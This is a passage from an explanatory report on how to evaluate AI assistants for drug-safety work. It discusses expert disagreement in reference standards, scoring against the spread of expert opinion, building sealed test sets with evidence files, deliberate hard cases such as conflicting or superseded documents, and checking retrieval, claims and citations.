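The 80% result therefore shows that a model can reproduce this panel's clearer ratings from neatly structured case data. It is much weaker evidence about doubtful cases, because only 12% of the pairs were rated "possible", whereas "possible" and "probable" are the usual ratings in practice. If the model kept the same success rate for each of those two ratings, its accuracy on a collection split evenly between them would be about 53%.

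The precision of 0.697 for "certain", the rarest category, would probably be lower on a random sample. To test this category, the researchers had to add five cases with "certain" pairs, because the first 50 contained none. CIOMS warns that adding positive examples to a test set makes precision look better than it would be in ordinary use.

*Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification* asked models to name the one medicine most likely to have caused each event. The researchers drew 50 reports and scored 45, because in the other five every recorded start date fell after the event. The models named a medicine on the experts' list in 87% to 92% of cases. Pharmacy students did so in 87%, and the label in the FDA's database, which usually reflects the reporter's opinion, matched the list in 78%.

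However, the experts named a single suspect in only 17 of the 45 cases. In the other 28 they named two or more, and naming any one of them counted as a hit. Each report listed at most 11 medicines, so in a case with six suspects a random choice would succeed at least about 55% of the time. The score shows that the models usually pick a plausible suspect, but it can't show whether they would find the others, which they would need to do to answer a multifactorial question. The researchers also caution that expert evaluation is not absolute truth.

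This result and Ha and colleagues' also should not count as two separate confirmations. The two teams share several members, and both began with 50 reports from 2024 and 325 drug assessments, so they probably used largely the same cases.

MARCA has a larger set of 1,562 drug-event pairs, but they come from only 215 reports, and one report supplied 371 of them. The 79.4% agreement on the final category corresponds to a kappa of 0.587, and rating every pair "doubtful" would have produced 56% agreement. The experts rated only ten pairs "probable" and none "definite", and assessments made with the tool matched six of those ten. The study therefore provides little evidence about cases in which the medicine probably caused the event.

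Percentage agreement on individual Naranjo questions can be misleading. On the question about timing, agreement was 96.8%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.491 because nearly every pair scored zero on both sides. On five other questions, every pair scored zero, so agreement was perfect but uninformative. Kappa was lowest, at 0.269, on whether something else could have caused the event, a question that often separates "possible" from "probable".

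The agreement is harder to interpret because the same junior assessor scored the cases for the reference standard and converted the tool's explanations into Naranjo scores. A senior expert reviewed the reference scores, but some of the agreement may still reflect the junior assessor's habits, and the result doesn't show how the tool would perform without that person.

The Bayesian model in CIOMS's Use Case E avoids the problem of small numbers. It combines factors such as timing and the effect of restarting a medicine to estimate whether a drug-event pair is causally related. Researchers trained it on 50,000 cases from a drug company's database and tested it on 20,000 others. It found nine in ten of the pairs that the company's experts had judged to be related (sensitivity 0.900), but about 22% of its positive answers contradicted the experts' judgements (precision 0.778). Its F1 score was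 0.83.

The ground truth here is the company's own past judgements. If its physicians tended to blame the medicine whenever they were unsure, the model would learn to do the same and score well for it. The model's inputs also included the original reporter's opinion about the cause, which may have influenced the physicians too. The figures show that the model can imitate one company's practice on the kind of reports it was trained on, but not that the practice was right or that another company's experts would agree.

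### Majority votes and disputed questions

A majority vote reduces the influence of any one expert, but the result still depends on who votes. In the 100-question example, suppose a third expert decides the 20 disputed questions. The assistant's F1 is 0.85 if this expert always sides with A and 0.71 if they always side with B. It could range from 0.64, if the third expert disagreed with the assistant on all 20, to 0.93, if they agreed on all 20.

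Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, argue that an adjudicator's answer is one more opinion, since a different adjudicator might have chosen differently. In their simple model, *p* is the share of experts who choose the majority answer to a yes-or-no question. Another expert from the same group has a probability *p* of matching that answer, so that expert's expected accuracy is also *p*. If *p* is 0.6, an expert who answers 100 questions has only about a 1 in 60,000 chance of matching the majority on 80 or more. If *p* is 0.9, the chance is 99%.

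Expected F1 also depends on *m*, the share of questions whose majority answer is yes:

expected F1 = 2*mp* / (2*mp* + 1 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.9, an expert can expect an F1 of 0.90 when half the answers are yes, 0.64 when a tenth are, and 0.15 when a hundredth are. An F1 of 0.64 might therefore be poor on one test set and as good as an expert's on another. Serious reactions are rare, so this matters when comparing scores from different safety collections.

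One response is to drop the disputed questions. Elangovan and colleagues give a good reason to look at the agreed ones separately, because disputed cases can hide a large gap in ability. In their study, five radiologists labelled 500 chest X-rays, and three other radiologists and several AI models, since superseded, then read the same images. One task was to spot medical devices such as tubes. On images where the five had split three to two, Gemini 3 had an F1 of 0.75 and the three radiologists averaged 0.72. On images where all five agreed, Gemini 3 had 0.76 and the three radiologists averaged 0.98.

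The result for enlarged hearts is weaker evidence, although it looks even more dramatic. Over all images, Gemini 3 had an F1 of 0.66, close to the radiologists' 0.68. On the unanimous images, its F1 was 0.35 and theirs was 0.70. Only about six of those 162 unanimous images showed an enlarged heart, so one or two different answers could have changed the F1 considerably.

Dropping disputed questions produces the best score in the 100-question example, 0.90, but does so by removing a fifth of the test, and those may be the questions on which a safety physician most wants help. Elangovan and colleagues instead recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement, along with the number of questions, the number of experts and the share of positive answers at each level. This is more informative than a single score, though it requires several experts to answer every question.

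### Scoring against the spread of expert answers

Another fix is to keep the disagreement in the reference standard. *The problem with the ‘truth’*, a paper on diagnosing endometriosis, proposes that when three radiologists read a scan differently, the label should record the distribution of their opinions instead of a forced consensus.

The evaluator can reward correct reports of disagreement without rewarding evasion by scoring the assistant's probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, the score is the squared difference between the probability of "yes" that the assistant gives and the share of experts who answered yes. Lower scores are better. If the experts split evenly, a flat "yes" or "no" scores 0.25, and an answer that reports an even split scores 0. Over the 100 questions, the original assistant averages 0.10, because it contradicts both experts on five questions and gives a flat answer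 to 20 disputed ones. If it reported an even split on those 20, its average would improve to 0.05. An assistant that reported an even split on every question would average 0.20.

However, two experts can give only a rough idea of the spread, so their agreement is much weaker evidence of consensus than it looks. Suppose that, before asking anyone, an evaluator considers every possible share of yes answers among qualified experts equally likely. If two out of two experts then answer yes, there is still a 12.5% chance that most experts would answer no. If five out of five answer yes, the chance falls to 1.6%.

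Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, included uncertainty about the correct answer in the score. They tested a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs against dermatologists' ranked lists of possible diagnoses. They calculated which distributions of opinion were plausible given the lists, rather than combining the lists into one answer. They then drew many of these distributions at random and scored the model against the top diagnosis in each, which produced a range of scores. If the top diagnosis keeps changing between draws, the reference standard for that photograph is unreliable.

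In a dermatology study, a large part of the dataset had uncertain answers, and the standard scoring method severely overestimated the model's performance. The results moved by several percentage points depending on how reliable the researchers assumed the dermatologists to be. Nobody can measure that reliability directly, so an evaluator who has to assume it should report results for several assumed levels.

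Ignoring disagreement among experts can lead users to trust a system too much. Some systems give a set of possible answers that is meant to contain the right one a chosen proportion of the time. Stutz (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, reports that sets designed to cover 72% of diagnoses fell short by 10% on average when the designers used the experts' voted labels.

Stutz and colleagues point out that better training or more experts can reduce disagreement that comes from mistakes, but not disagreement that comes from missing information. The evaluator can't tell which kind it is from the spread of answers alone, and so also needs the experts' explanations.

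Scoring against a spread of expert judgements still measures agreement with experts, so if most of them share a mistaken belief, an assistant that repeats it will score well. The method also needs a probability, but a safety assistant writes prose. Somebody has to decide whether "a contribution cannot be excluded" means 10% or 40%, and two readers may choose differently.

### Comparing the assistant with the experts' own disagreement

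An evaluator can also ask whether the assistant differs from the experts more than they differ from each other. Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues address this question in *Discrepancy Ratio* for fields such as medical imaging, where experts often disagree. In the 100-question example, the assistant disagrees with A on 11 questions and with B on 19, while A and B disagree with each other on 20, so the assistant passes this test.

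A more formal version, the alternative annotator test, leaves out one expert at a time and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining experts at least as well as the left-out expert does (*STATe-of-Thoughts*, 2026). *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exam questions, used the test to decide whether a combination of language models could grade answers in place of lawyers. Three legal experts graded 50 answers from 0 to 10. In all three rounds, the combined models' grades were closer to the average of the other two experts than the left-out expert's grades were. Combining several models probably helped, because an average avoids the extreme grades that one person sometimes gives.

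The test needs experts who have judged enough of the same items, which can be difficult to arrange. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, 288 people each rated only ten pairs of texts, too few to test the model against each person. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) began with 318 cases that three dermatologists had all found clear enough to judge, but could use only 78 of them because of how the public data recorded the labels. The dermatologists had been less confident about those 78 than about the rest, so the test was harder than the original collection. *AltRA-Test* (2026) offers a version that does not need the same experts throughout. It repeatedly replaces one human answer to an item with the model's answer and measures the effect on agreement. This could suit a safety department whose physicians each have time for only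 some of the questions.

None of these versions works well where experts disagree most. On the 20 disputed questions in the example, A and B never agree, but a coin toss would match each of them about half the time and so pass the test easily. An evaluator should therefore run the comparison separately on questions where experts largely agree, because a weak assistant can't benefit from their differences there.

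Passing also reveals little about how serious the assistant's errors are. In the example, the assistant misses three links that both experts accept and asserts two that both reject. These five answers barely affect a comparison of overall disagreement, but the evaluator should read them first because one of the missed links could involve a case of liver failure.

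## Building a test set without an answer key

All of these scores depend on which questions the evaluator asks and what the experts write down about them. A contested question has no answer key, but experts can still record which documents matter, what a good answer has to mention, and which statements would be wrong whichever side is right. They should finish this record before anyone sees the assistant's output, because a fluent answer can influence their idea of a good one.

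### Choosing and sealing the questions

Test questions depend on the assistant's intended use, so the evaluator first defines who will ask questions, which documents the assistant will search, and what staff will do with the answers. An assistant that drafts replies to regulators needs different test questions from one that helps staff assess signals. For signal detection, CIOMS considers past signals a better test than well-known reactions already on the label, because their reporting patterns differ. CIOMS also suggests deciding which requests a more capable system should refuse. If the assistant must not give dosing advice for a named patient, a few test questions should ask for such advice.

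The next step is to sample real past questions. The assistant's query log is the obvious source, but it contains only the questions people thought worth asking it. Old emails to the safety team, regulators' questions and past signal assessments help fill the gaps. The evaluator groups the questions by product, document type, language and the four kinds of question, then draws at random within the groups. Ten products, four document types, three languages and four kinds of question make 480 combinations, which is too many for most test sets, so it is more practical to include enough questions from each product, document type, language and kind to report results for each separately.

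Leaving a group out of a test set can hide a serious fault. In *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports*, Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of UMC's software for finding duplicates in VigiBase, WHO's global database of case reports. In one African country with 19,042 reports, the older version flagged 42,933 pairs as duplicates. A doctor checked 15 of those pairs and found no true duplicates. The same version's precision was 41% on a random sample from the whole database, and nobody could have detected this failure from that figure alone.

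The evaluator then freezes a dated copy of the collection, including the search index and the access rights of a typical user. Otherwise, an answer written in February can become wrong when a periodic report arrives in March. Barrett and colleagues, for example, used a fixed copy of VigiBase from 2 January 2023.

The evaluator hides the test questions from the developers. CIOMS advises developers to finalise their design decisions before they first open a test set, as Barrett and colleagues did. CIOMS also warns of subtler overlap, such as tuning a tool on the same few medicines that the test covers. Questions about the same old signal should all go into the sealed test set or all into the developers' practice set. Questions from feedback sessions, like those in Use Case G, belong in the practice set because the developers have already worked on them. A test question should also move to the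 practice set once the developers have studied the assistant's answer to it.

### The evidence file

An evidence file for each question replaces the answer key. Experts compile it from the frozen collection. It lists the relevant documents, the points any answer must contain, the positions a competent expert could hold, and the statements that would be wrong under all of those positions. Here is an invented file:

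| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Do the liver cases received by 30 June 2026 justify a new warning for medicine X? (contested judgement) |
| Relevant documents | Six case reports; the final report of trial 14; the 2026 periodic report; the 2024 periodic report, now out of date |
| Required points | The six reports describe four patients. Two recovered after stopping the medicine and had no other known cause. One had hepatitis B. One had no liver tests before treatment. In trial 14, severely raised liver enzymes occurred in 2 of 410 patients on the medicine and none of 405 on placebo. |
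| Defensible positions | Add a warning now, because two patients have no other known explanation. Or wait for more cases, because the numbers are small, and ask doctors for liver tests in the meantime. |
| Wrong under both positions | "Six patients had liver injury." "Trial 14 found no liver problems." "These cases prove that medicine X injures the liver." |
| Compiled by | Three physicians working separately, from the collection as of 1 July 2026 |

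An answer can support either position and get full credit if it contains the required points and none of the wrong statements. For a look-up question, the file may need only one passage and one value.

Each position in the file needs a named expert who would defend it and the passages that support it, because a file that accepts every position is useless. The list of required points also needs a limit, and a sensible rule is to include a point only if leaving it out could change the reader's decision. Without such a rule, experts tend to list everything they noticed, and the longest answers score highest.

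The experts should also decide whether the assistant has to take a side. On paracetamol and autism it does, because most of the evidence points one way. On medicine X, with only four patients, it could reasonably set out both positions without choosing one.

The assistant must have access to everything in the file. National centres gave Barrett and colleagues lists of confirmed duplicates, but some of the reports shared with VigiBase lacked the details needed to recognise them, so even a human assessor could not have found every duplicate. A physician can create the same problem by adding to the file what they remember a hospital saying by phone, if the assistant has no record of the call.

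### Rules for the experts

CIOMS recommends an explicit annotation guideline for any new reference standard. For evidence files, the guideline should define what counts as a relevant document, a separate patient and a conflict between sources. Writing it can also help colleagues discover that they have been applying different rules. When evaluators reuse old judgements, CIOMS advises checking that they fit the current definitions and leaving out any based on outdated principles.

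CIOMS also suggests having several people annotate at least some of the same material, preferably without knowing which AI model the test is for. This reduces conflicts of interest and confirmation bias. Blinding is difficult when the department's staff already know which assistant it has bought, so physicians from another team or outside the company may be better annotators.

The experts should not use the assistant, or another language model, to draft the files, because an assistant would score well against a file it had helped to write. CIOMS warns of a "vicious circle" in which people use AI-generated information as a reference standard for later models without knowing where it came from. The frozen collection may already contain model-drafted documents, so the file should mark any that staff know about.

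Experts who search separately can also estimate how many documents they have missed. Suppose one finds 20 relevant documents, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. Together they have found 25. The estimated total is

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

so about five are probably still missing. The calculation assumes that the two searches were independent. If both experts typed the same words into the same search tool, they probably missed the same documents, and the true total is higher.

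### Deliberate hard cases

A random sample may contain few of the situations in which assistants fail most seriously, so the evaluator should add some on purpose.

Some questions should have no answer in the collection. The most useful ones look answerable because the documents cover a closely related subject. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, asked how sodium affects the hormone prolactin, but supplied only abstracts about how prolactin affects sodium. On 481 questions with insufficient evidence, eight language models responded properly 78% of the time on average. The average rose to 88% when the researchers told the models that the evidence was insufficient and how to respond.

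A proper response also must not turn missing evidence into a denial. The assistant can accurately say that the collection contains no report of liver failure, but "no patient had liver failure" would be an unsupported claim. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark of unanswerable questions, counts such denials separately. Models denied the question's premise in 32.4% of their responses without retrieval and in 13.8% with a single round of retrieval.

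To test how an assistant handles superseded documents, an evaluator needs questions whose answers changed between versions. The evaluator should ask for both the current and an earlier answer, because an assistant that always picks the newest document will get the earlier one wrong. *VersionRAG* (2025) includes 547 questions on 355 dated versions of five UK laws, and 869 on versions of software documentation. Two annotators checked 120 of its reference answers and found two with the versions in the wrong order, so people who write a test set can make this mistake too. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) pairs each question with one correct document and several that are outdated, false or irrelevant, so an evaluator can see which kind of document misled the assistant.

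The same patient can appear in several documents when a follow-up isn't linked to the first report, two people report the case, or several organisations find it in the same journal article. Test files should therefore include a hospital report, a follow-up and a published article about one patient, along with similar reports about different people, which are common after vaccination campaigns. The assistant should then be asked how many patients there were. Barrett and colleagues' two annotators reached a kappa of only 0.67 on which pairs were duplicates, so for some files graders will have to accept "three or four patients" as an answer.

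A question can also contain a false premise, such as "Why did trial 14 find more liver failure in older patients?" when the trial found no such difference. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) found that reasoning models left 26% to 42% of false premises unchallenged in tests on health, science and general knowledge. The result also depended on how strongly the question expressed the premise, so the evaluator should word each premise both tentatively and confidently. *MedRedFlag* (2026), which studies misconceptions in patients' questions, scores every false assumption separately. A response gets the point only if it clearly addresses the assumption, and the scorer must copy out the sentences that do so.

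### Tests with conflicting documents

The last hard case is a pair of documents that contradict each other. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) tested six small open-weight models on yes-or-no health questions, each paired with one web page that supported the correct answer and one that contradicted it.

| What the model received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No document | 82% |
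| Correct document only | 92% |
| Incorrect document only | 43% |
| Both, correct one first | 83% |
| Both, incorrect one first | 71% |

Reversing the order of two conflicting documents changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of a model's answers. In an assistant, the search software usually sets the order, and a slightly reworded question could alter it. An evaluator should run each conflicting pair in both orders and count the answers that change. Larger models may be less sensitive to order, but the test is easy to repeat.

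Asking a model for a balanced answer may not help much. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 disputed questions with conflicting web pages, then split the answers into single claims. Depending on the model, 51% to 54% of the claims were supported by one page and contradicted by another. Asking for a balanced answer lowered GPT-5.4 Mini's figure from 51.3% to 50.4%, while a stronger version of the instruction raised Qwen3's from 53.9% to 55.8%. A contradicted claim may still be true, but the reader needs to know that another document contradicts it.

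Zhang and colleagues ran a larger test, with 3,602 questions and two to four research abstracts for each. In 780 of the questions, the abstracts disagreed and nothing in them explained why. On average, the models wrongly classified 35% of these disagreements as differences that the study conditions could explain. The researchers then told the models that the conflict was real and instructed them to commit to one conclusion. The models matched the reference conclusion on only 4% to 34% of these questions, compared with at least 83% where the abstracts agreed. In 69% of the failures, the model did not choose a main conclusion.

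These low scores partly reflect the answer key, which accepts one conclusion and counts hedging as failure. In one example, some rat studies found that the heart hormone ANP stimulates renin release and others found that it inhibits it, but the key accepts only inhibition. A careful expert might decline to choose, and an evidence file could allow that. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, often did choose, and 42% of its failures were conclusions that one of the abstracts supported. Several models also ran with reasoning off or at a minimum, so the results probably understate their ability.

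Pressure to choose also made the answers worse. When the models received the category and the instructions, the share of answers properly grounded in the abstracts fell by 3.8 percentage points, and the share that were internally consistent fell by 6.0. An evaluator who demands a verdict on every contested question may therefore encourage models to give unsupported reasons.

*Contradictions in Context* (Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions about medicines, using Australian patient leaflets as the answer key. It reports that contradictory abstracts reduced the word overlap between the models' answers and the leaflets by 18.2%, but its results table gives about 12%. The overlap also fell by about 9% with the least contradictory abstracts, so most of the decline happened without much contradiction, perhaps because both sets of abstracts were less relevant to the question.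 Word overlap is also a poor measure of safety, since "take with food" and "do not take with food" share most of their words.

Answer keys can also contain plain mistakes. Liu and colleagues examined 50 disagreements between their scoring software and the reference labels, and traced 28 to faulty labels, some of which were out of date. Somebody should check each evidence file that the assistant contradicts, along with some that it agrees with, because correcting only the files it contradicts can raise its score but never lower it. Each correction needs a date and a reason, and has to apply to every assistant in the comparison.

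### Rare events and enriched test sets

Serious reactions are rare, so evaluators often add examples of them to a test set, which is called enrichment. Norén, Meldau and Ellenius (2025), in *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition*, warn that performance can look too good when a test set has an unrealistic balance of positive and negative cases or lacks difficult positive ones. An unrealistic balance distorts precision, and a lack of difficult positive cases distorts recall.

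Precision depends on how common the event is. If *r* is recall, *f* is the share of negative cases that the tool wrongly flags, and *s* is the share of all cases that are positive, then

precision = *rs* / (*rs* + *f*(1 − *s*))

Suppose a tool finds 90% of the case reports that describe liver injury and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If half the test reports describe liver injury, its precision is 95%. If only 1% of reports in everyday use describe liver injury, the same tool's precision is 15%, so most of its alerts are false.

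Adding examples that are easy to find to a test set inflates the measured recall. For example, 70 of 100 reports of liver injury might use those words, while the other 30 only list abnormal test results. A tool that finds 63 of the 70 and 12 of the 30 has a recall of 75%. An evaluator who collected test cases by searching for "liver injury" would see only the 70 and report a recall of 90%.

The source of the test examples can greatly affect measured recall. For Barrett and colleagues' duplicate-detection software, recall for medicines ranged from 40% to 86% across five test sets. Some of those sets relied on an identifier that links reports, which the software also used to detect duplicates, so the researchers measured recall without it as well. To estimate precision, they ran the software on random pairs of reports until it had flagged 100, which took 20.5 billion pairs, and 54 of the 100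 were real duplicates. CIOMS recommends random sampling for estimating precision, but points out that the sample can't be used to estimate recall and needs redoing or extending if the model changes.

The same problem affects a test set that deliberately includes many hard cases. Suppose contested questions make up 40% of the test but only 10% of everyday use, and the assistant passes 50% of them and 90% of the rest. Its overall pass rate is 74% on the test but would be 86% in everyday use. The evaluator should report the pass rate for each group separately and, if anyone needs a single figure, weight the groups by their frequency in everyday use. Norén and colleagues also propose examining individual cases in a structured way, since an average cannot show which cases the tool missed.

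### Hindsight, company views and copied opinions

Past signals are attractive test questions because the documents exist and somebody has already reached a decision. But CIOMS notes that experts can't be blinded to historical signals. A physician who knows that a warning followed in 2024 may find the 2022 evidence more convincing than it looked at the time. The evaluator can limit this bias by including only documents available just before the decision, asking what the evidence supported on that date, and giving the file to experts who work on other medicines. *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset* (2026) concerns signal-detection reference data that include dates, which an evaluator needs for this kind of test.

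The outcome may also be in the language model's training data, which can include later news or labels. A simple check is to run the historical questions with retrieval switched off. Some correct answers will be guesses, so the result needs a baseline. In *DeclineCraft*, a model whose training data predated all the relevant web pages scored 19.8% without retrieval. None of the models with unknown training dates scored higher, so the audit found no evidence that they had learned those pages.

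Choosing only signals that led to a warning creates another form of hindsight bias, because an assistant that always concludes the medicine caused the harm would score well. Few of the potential signals that EMA staff review reach the agency's safety committee, so the test set should include many questions about potential signals that led to no warning.

A company's own experts usually know its official position, and some may have written it. If the company has told regulators that hepatitis explains the liver cases, its physicians may leave "add a warning now" off the list of defensible positions. The assistant will probably retrieve and repeat the company's assessment, so its agreement with the physicians would not be independent evidence that the assessment is right. At least one expert on each contested question should come from outside the company, and all the experts should read the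 original cases before the company's conclusions. The evaluator can then compare the insiders' and outsiders' drafts to see whether the insiders list fewer points against the medicine.

A file signed by three experts may also contain only one person's opinion, if two of them merely approved the third's draft. This kind of agreement can mislead. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, two reviewers judged labels and answers that software had proposed, and agreed 88% of the time on whether the category was right. But they accepted most of the proposals, so much of that agreement could be chance, and kappa is at most about 0.4. Experts should write their lists separately and then merge them, keeping the drafts and recording who proposed each point. If nearly every point in the merged file comes from one person, the evaluator should ask another expert to start again from the documents.

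## Checking retrieval, claims and citations

Once the evidence files are finished, the evaluator can run the assistant on the sealed questions and compare its answers with the documents. A bad answer can come from a bad search or bad writing, which need different fixes. If the search software never found the report of a patient's hepatitis, giving the language model better instructions won't correct the omission.

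### Testing retrieval on its own

The first measure is how many of the documents in the evidence file the software found:

retrieval recall = relevant documents retrieved / relevant documents in the evidence file

The file for medicine X, the invented example above, lists nine documents. If the software retrieves seven of them, its recall is 78%. To count them, the evaluator needs a log of the passages that reached the model, because the references in an answer show only what the model cited. The evaluator also needs to check the passages themselves, because the software could retrieve the title page of a trial report but miss the liver results on page 212.

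The evaluator should also check which documents are missing. Losing two follow-up reports on a patient whom other reports describe may do little harm, but losing the only report on the patient with hepatitis B removes an alternative explanation from the answer.

To separate search failures from writing failures, the evaluator can run each question a second time and give the model the right documents. If the assistant still fails, the problem is in the writing. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of evaluations supported by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides its tasks in a similar way. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes one task in which teams searched the collection themselves and another in which they received a ranked list of passages and only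 had to write the answer.

A single recall figure doesn't show whether a search missed most of the evidence on one side. *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track* (Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which systems had to find research articles that support a given statement and articles that contradict it. *Negation is Not Semantic* (Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2026) reports human assessors' scores for eight of the entries. The best recall was 43% for supporting articles (on the strict scale) and 10% for contradicting ones. Three of the eight entries found no valid contradicting article, according to the results table. The evaluator should therefore calculate recall separately for documents that support a causal link and documents that count against it.

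Sahoo and colleagues also tested search methods on 188 scientific claims with known answers. They used mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a correct article always comes first in the results and 0.5 if it always comes second. Their most elaborate vector search scored 0.99 for supporting articles and 0.02 for contradicting ones. A filter that kept only sentences with negative phrases, such as "no evidence of", raised the score for contradicting articles to 0.77 with vector search and 0.75 with keyword search. Most of their system's success probably came from the filter, because keyword search scored only 0.11 without it, though Sahoo and colleagues give keyword search much of the credit. The filter would miss a contradiction with no negative phrase, such as "liver injury was equally common on placebo".

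The practice collection had about 5,000 abstracts. The official test used a collection of about 30 million, and the keyword version found under 7% of the contradicting articles in it. The two results use different measures, but the drop is large enough to show that a good result on a small sample may not carry over to a company's full collection.

### Estimating what every search missed

The two-list calculation in the previous section gives a rough estimate of how many documents the evidence file lacks. Pooling can find some of them. The evaluator runs several different searches, such as a keyword search, a vector search and a query by product code, and combines the top results of each. Experts judge every document in this pool without knowing which search found it.

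TREC has built its test collections this way for decades. In the 2025 track that Upadhyay and colleagues describe, 12 groups entered 46 sets of search results, and NIST's assessors had time to judge only the three sets that each group ranked highest. Evaluators usually treat documents outside the pool as irrelevant, so a new tool that finds relevant documents the other tools missed will look worse than it is. Evaluators can correct this by having experts judge any documents that only the new tool found before calculating its score.

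The best entry had a recall of only 24% in its first 100 results. That doesn't necessarily mean the search was poor, because a short list limits recall. If a question has 400 relevant passages, a list of 100 can contain at most 25% of them, and a list of ten at most 2.5%.

A random sample of the documents that no search retrieved shows how much the pool missed. Suppose a collection has 20,000 documents and the pool contains 300 of them, including 40 relevant ones. Experts read 500 of the other 19,700 and find 2 relevant ones. The estimated number missed is

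19,700 × 2 / 500 ≈ 79

so the pool found only about a third of the relevant documents. Even if the experts had found none in those 500, as many as 116 could remain, at 95% confidence. Sampling where relevant documents are likely to be is more efficient. If 1,200 of the unretrieved documents concern the medicine in question and experts find nothing relevant in 300 of them, they can rule out more than 10 missed documents in that group. They learn nothing about documents filed under the wrong medicine, so a small sample from the rest is still worthwhile.

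### Checking claims one at a time

The next step is to split each answer into claims, because a sentence can be only partly right. "In trial 14, two patients had severely raised liver enzymes, and both recovered after stopping medicine X" contains two claims, and the cited page may support only the first. Each claim has to make sense on its own, so the checker rewrites "both recovered" to name the patients, the trial and the medicine. Splitting the second claim again, into "both stopped" and "both recovered", would lose the order of events, which matters for causality assessment.

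Single claims are easier to judge than whole sentences. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of language models as judges, describes VeriFact, a system that checks summaries of hospital stays against patients' records. Three clinicians labelled 13,290 statements to test it. About 20% of the whole sentences were not valid statements to check, compared with 0.4% of the single claims. The clinicians' agreement ranged from 67% on sentences written by people to 89% on claims generated by a model, although part of that difference may come from who wrote the text.

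The checker then opens the cited passage for each claim and gives the claim one of four labels:

| Label | What the checker finds | Invented example for medicine X |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The cited passage backs the whole claim | "In trial 14, 2 of 410 patients on medicine X had severely raised liver enzymes", citing the trial report |
| Supported elsewhere | Only another document in the collection backs it | "One patient had hepatitis B", citing the trial report instead of the case report |
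| Unsupported | No document backs or contradicts it | "The injury is more common in women" |
| Contradicted | Reliable evidence in the collection shows that it is wrong | "Six patients had liver injury", when the six reports describe four patients |

A partly supported claim usually needs to be split further. If the cited passage supports a claim but a newer document contradicts the claim, the checker should record both, because the reader is misinformed even though the citation is accurate.

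A citation check needs to confirm that each reference supports the claim as well as that it exists. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,863 citations that AI agents gave in answers to biomedical research questions. Only 0.7% were invented, but 15.9% of the real ones did not support the claim. A language model made that judgement from titles and abstracts, so the full text may support some of the claims it judged unsupported.

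People also make mistakes when checking claims against sources. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, found that human assessors overlooked supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage. They also sometimes marked a claim as supported when the passage did not mention it, perhaps because they already knew it was true. Requiring the checker to quote the words that support each claim guards against both errors.

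A passage can be about the right subject and still fail to support what the assistant made of it. Before accepting a claim, the checker compares four details:

- **Strength.** An assessor wrote that a contribution from medicine X "cannot be excluded", and the assistant turned this into "medicine X contributed".
- **Population.** The trial enrolled only adults under 65, but the claim covers all patients.
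- **Dose.** Enzymes rose in patients on 40 mg a day, and the claim applies the result to the approved dose of 10 mg.
- **Date.** The number of cases comes from the 2024 periodic report, and the claim presents it as current.

A claim that fails any of these comparisons doesn't count as supported. The checker should record which comparison the claim failed, since an assistant that often overstates strength needs a different fix from one that retrieves old reports.

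### Source support, coverage and balance

Three measures summarise the results. Source support comes from the checker's labels, and the other two come from the required points in the evidence file:

source support = claims that the cited passage backs / all claims

coverage = required points in the answer / all required points

balance gap = coverage of points for the conclusion − coverage of points against it

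The denominator of source support includes claims without a citation. Leaving them out can raise an assistant's score considerably, as it did in TREC's 2024 track. Thakur and colleagues gave each sentence 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. They divided the total by the number of citations to get one score, and by the number of sentences to get another. If an answer has one fully supported sentence, one partly supported and one with no citation, the scores are 1.5/2 = 0.75 and 1.5/3 = 0.5. One entry in the track scored 0.70 by the first method and 0.45 by the second.

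A single claim in a synthesis may need support from several passages. For example, "Liver injury was more common with medicine X than with medicine Y" could require one report on each medicine. *DocLens* (2023), a method for evaluating medical text, therefore checks whether the cited sentences together support a statement. It also marks a citation as redundant if the statement doesn't need it. This is useful when an answer attaches five references to every sentence, because a physician who opens only one may pick one that doesn't support the claim.

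Coverage scoring follows a method from retrieval research, where the required points are called nuggets. In the TREC 2025 track, Upadhyay and colleagues divided nuggets into "vital" and "okay" and scored each answer by the share of vital nuggets it fully expressed. The best entry in the fully manual assessment scored 39%. *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (2025) counts a repeated point only once and separately scores how many of an answer's points have a citation that supports them.

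An evaluator has to decide in advance how to score vague points. If the file requires "one patient had hepatitis B", an answer that mentions only "other possible causes" gets no credit under a strict rule, because it hasn't given the reader that fact.

The balance gap is 0 when an answer covers both sides equally well. It is positive when the answer covers the case for the conclusion better, and negative when it covers the case against it better. Equal coverage doesn't require equal space. For example, an answer on paracetamol and autism that covers every required point will spend more words on the case against a causal link. The gap has to be reported alongside coverage, because an answer that omits every point on both sides also has a gap of 0.

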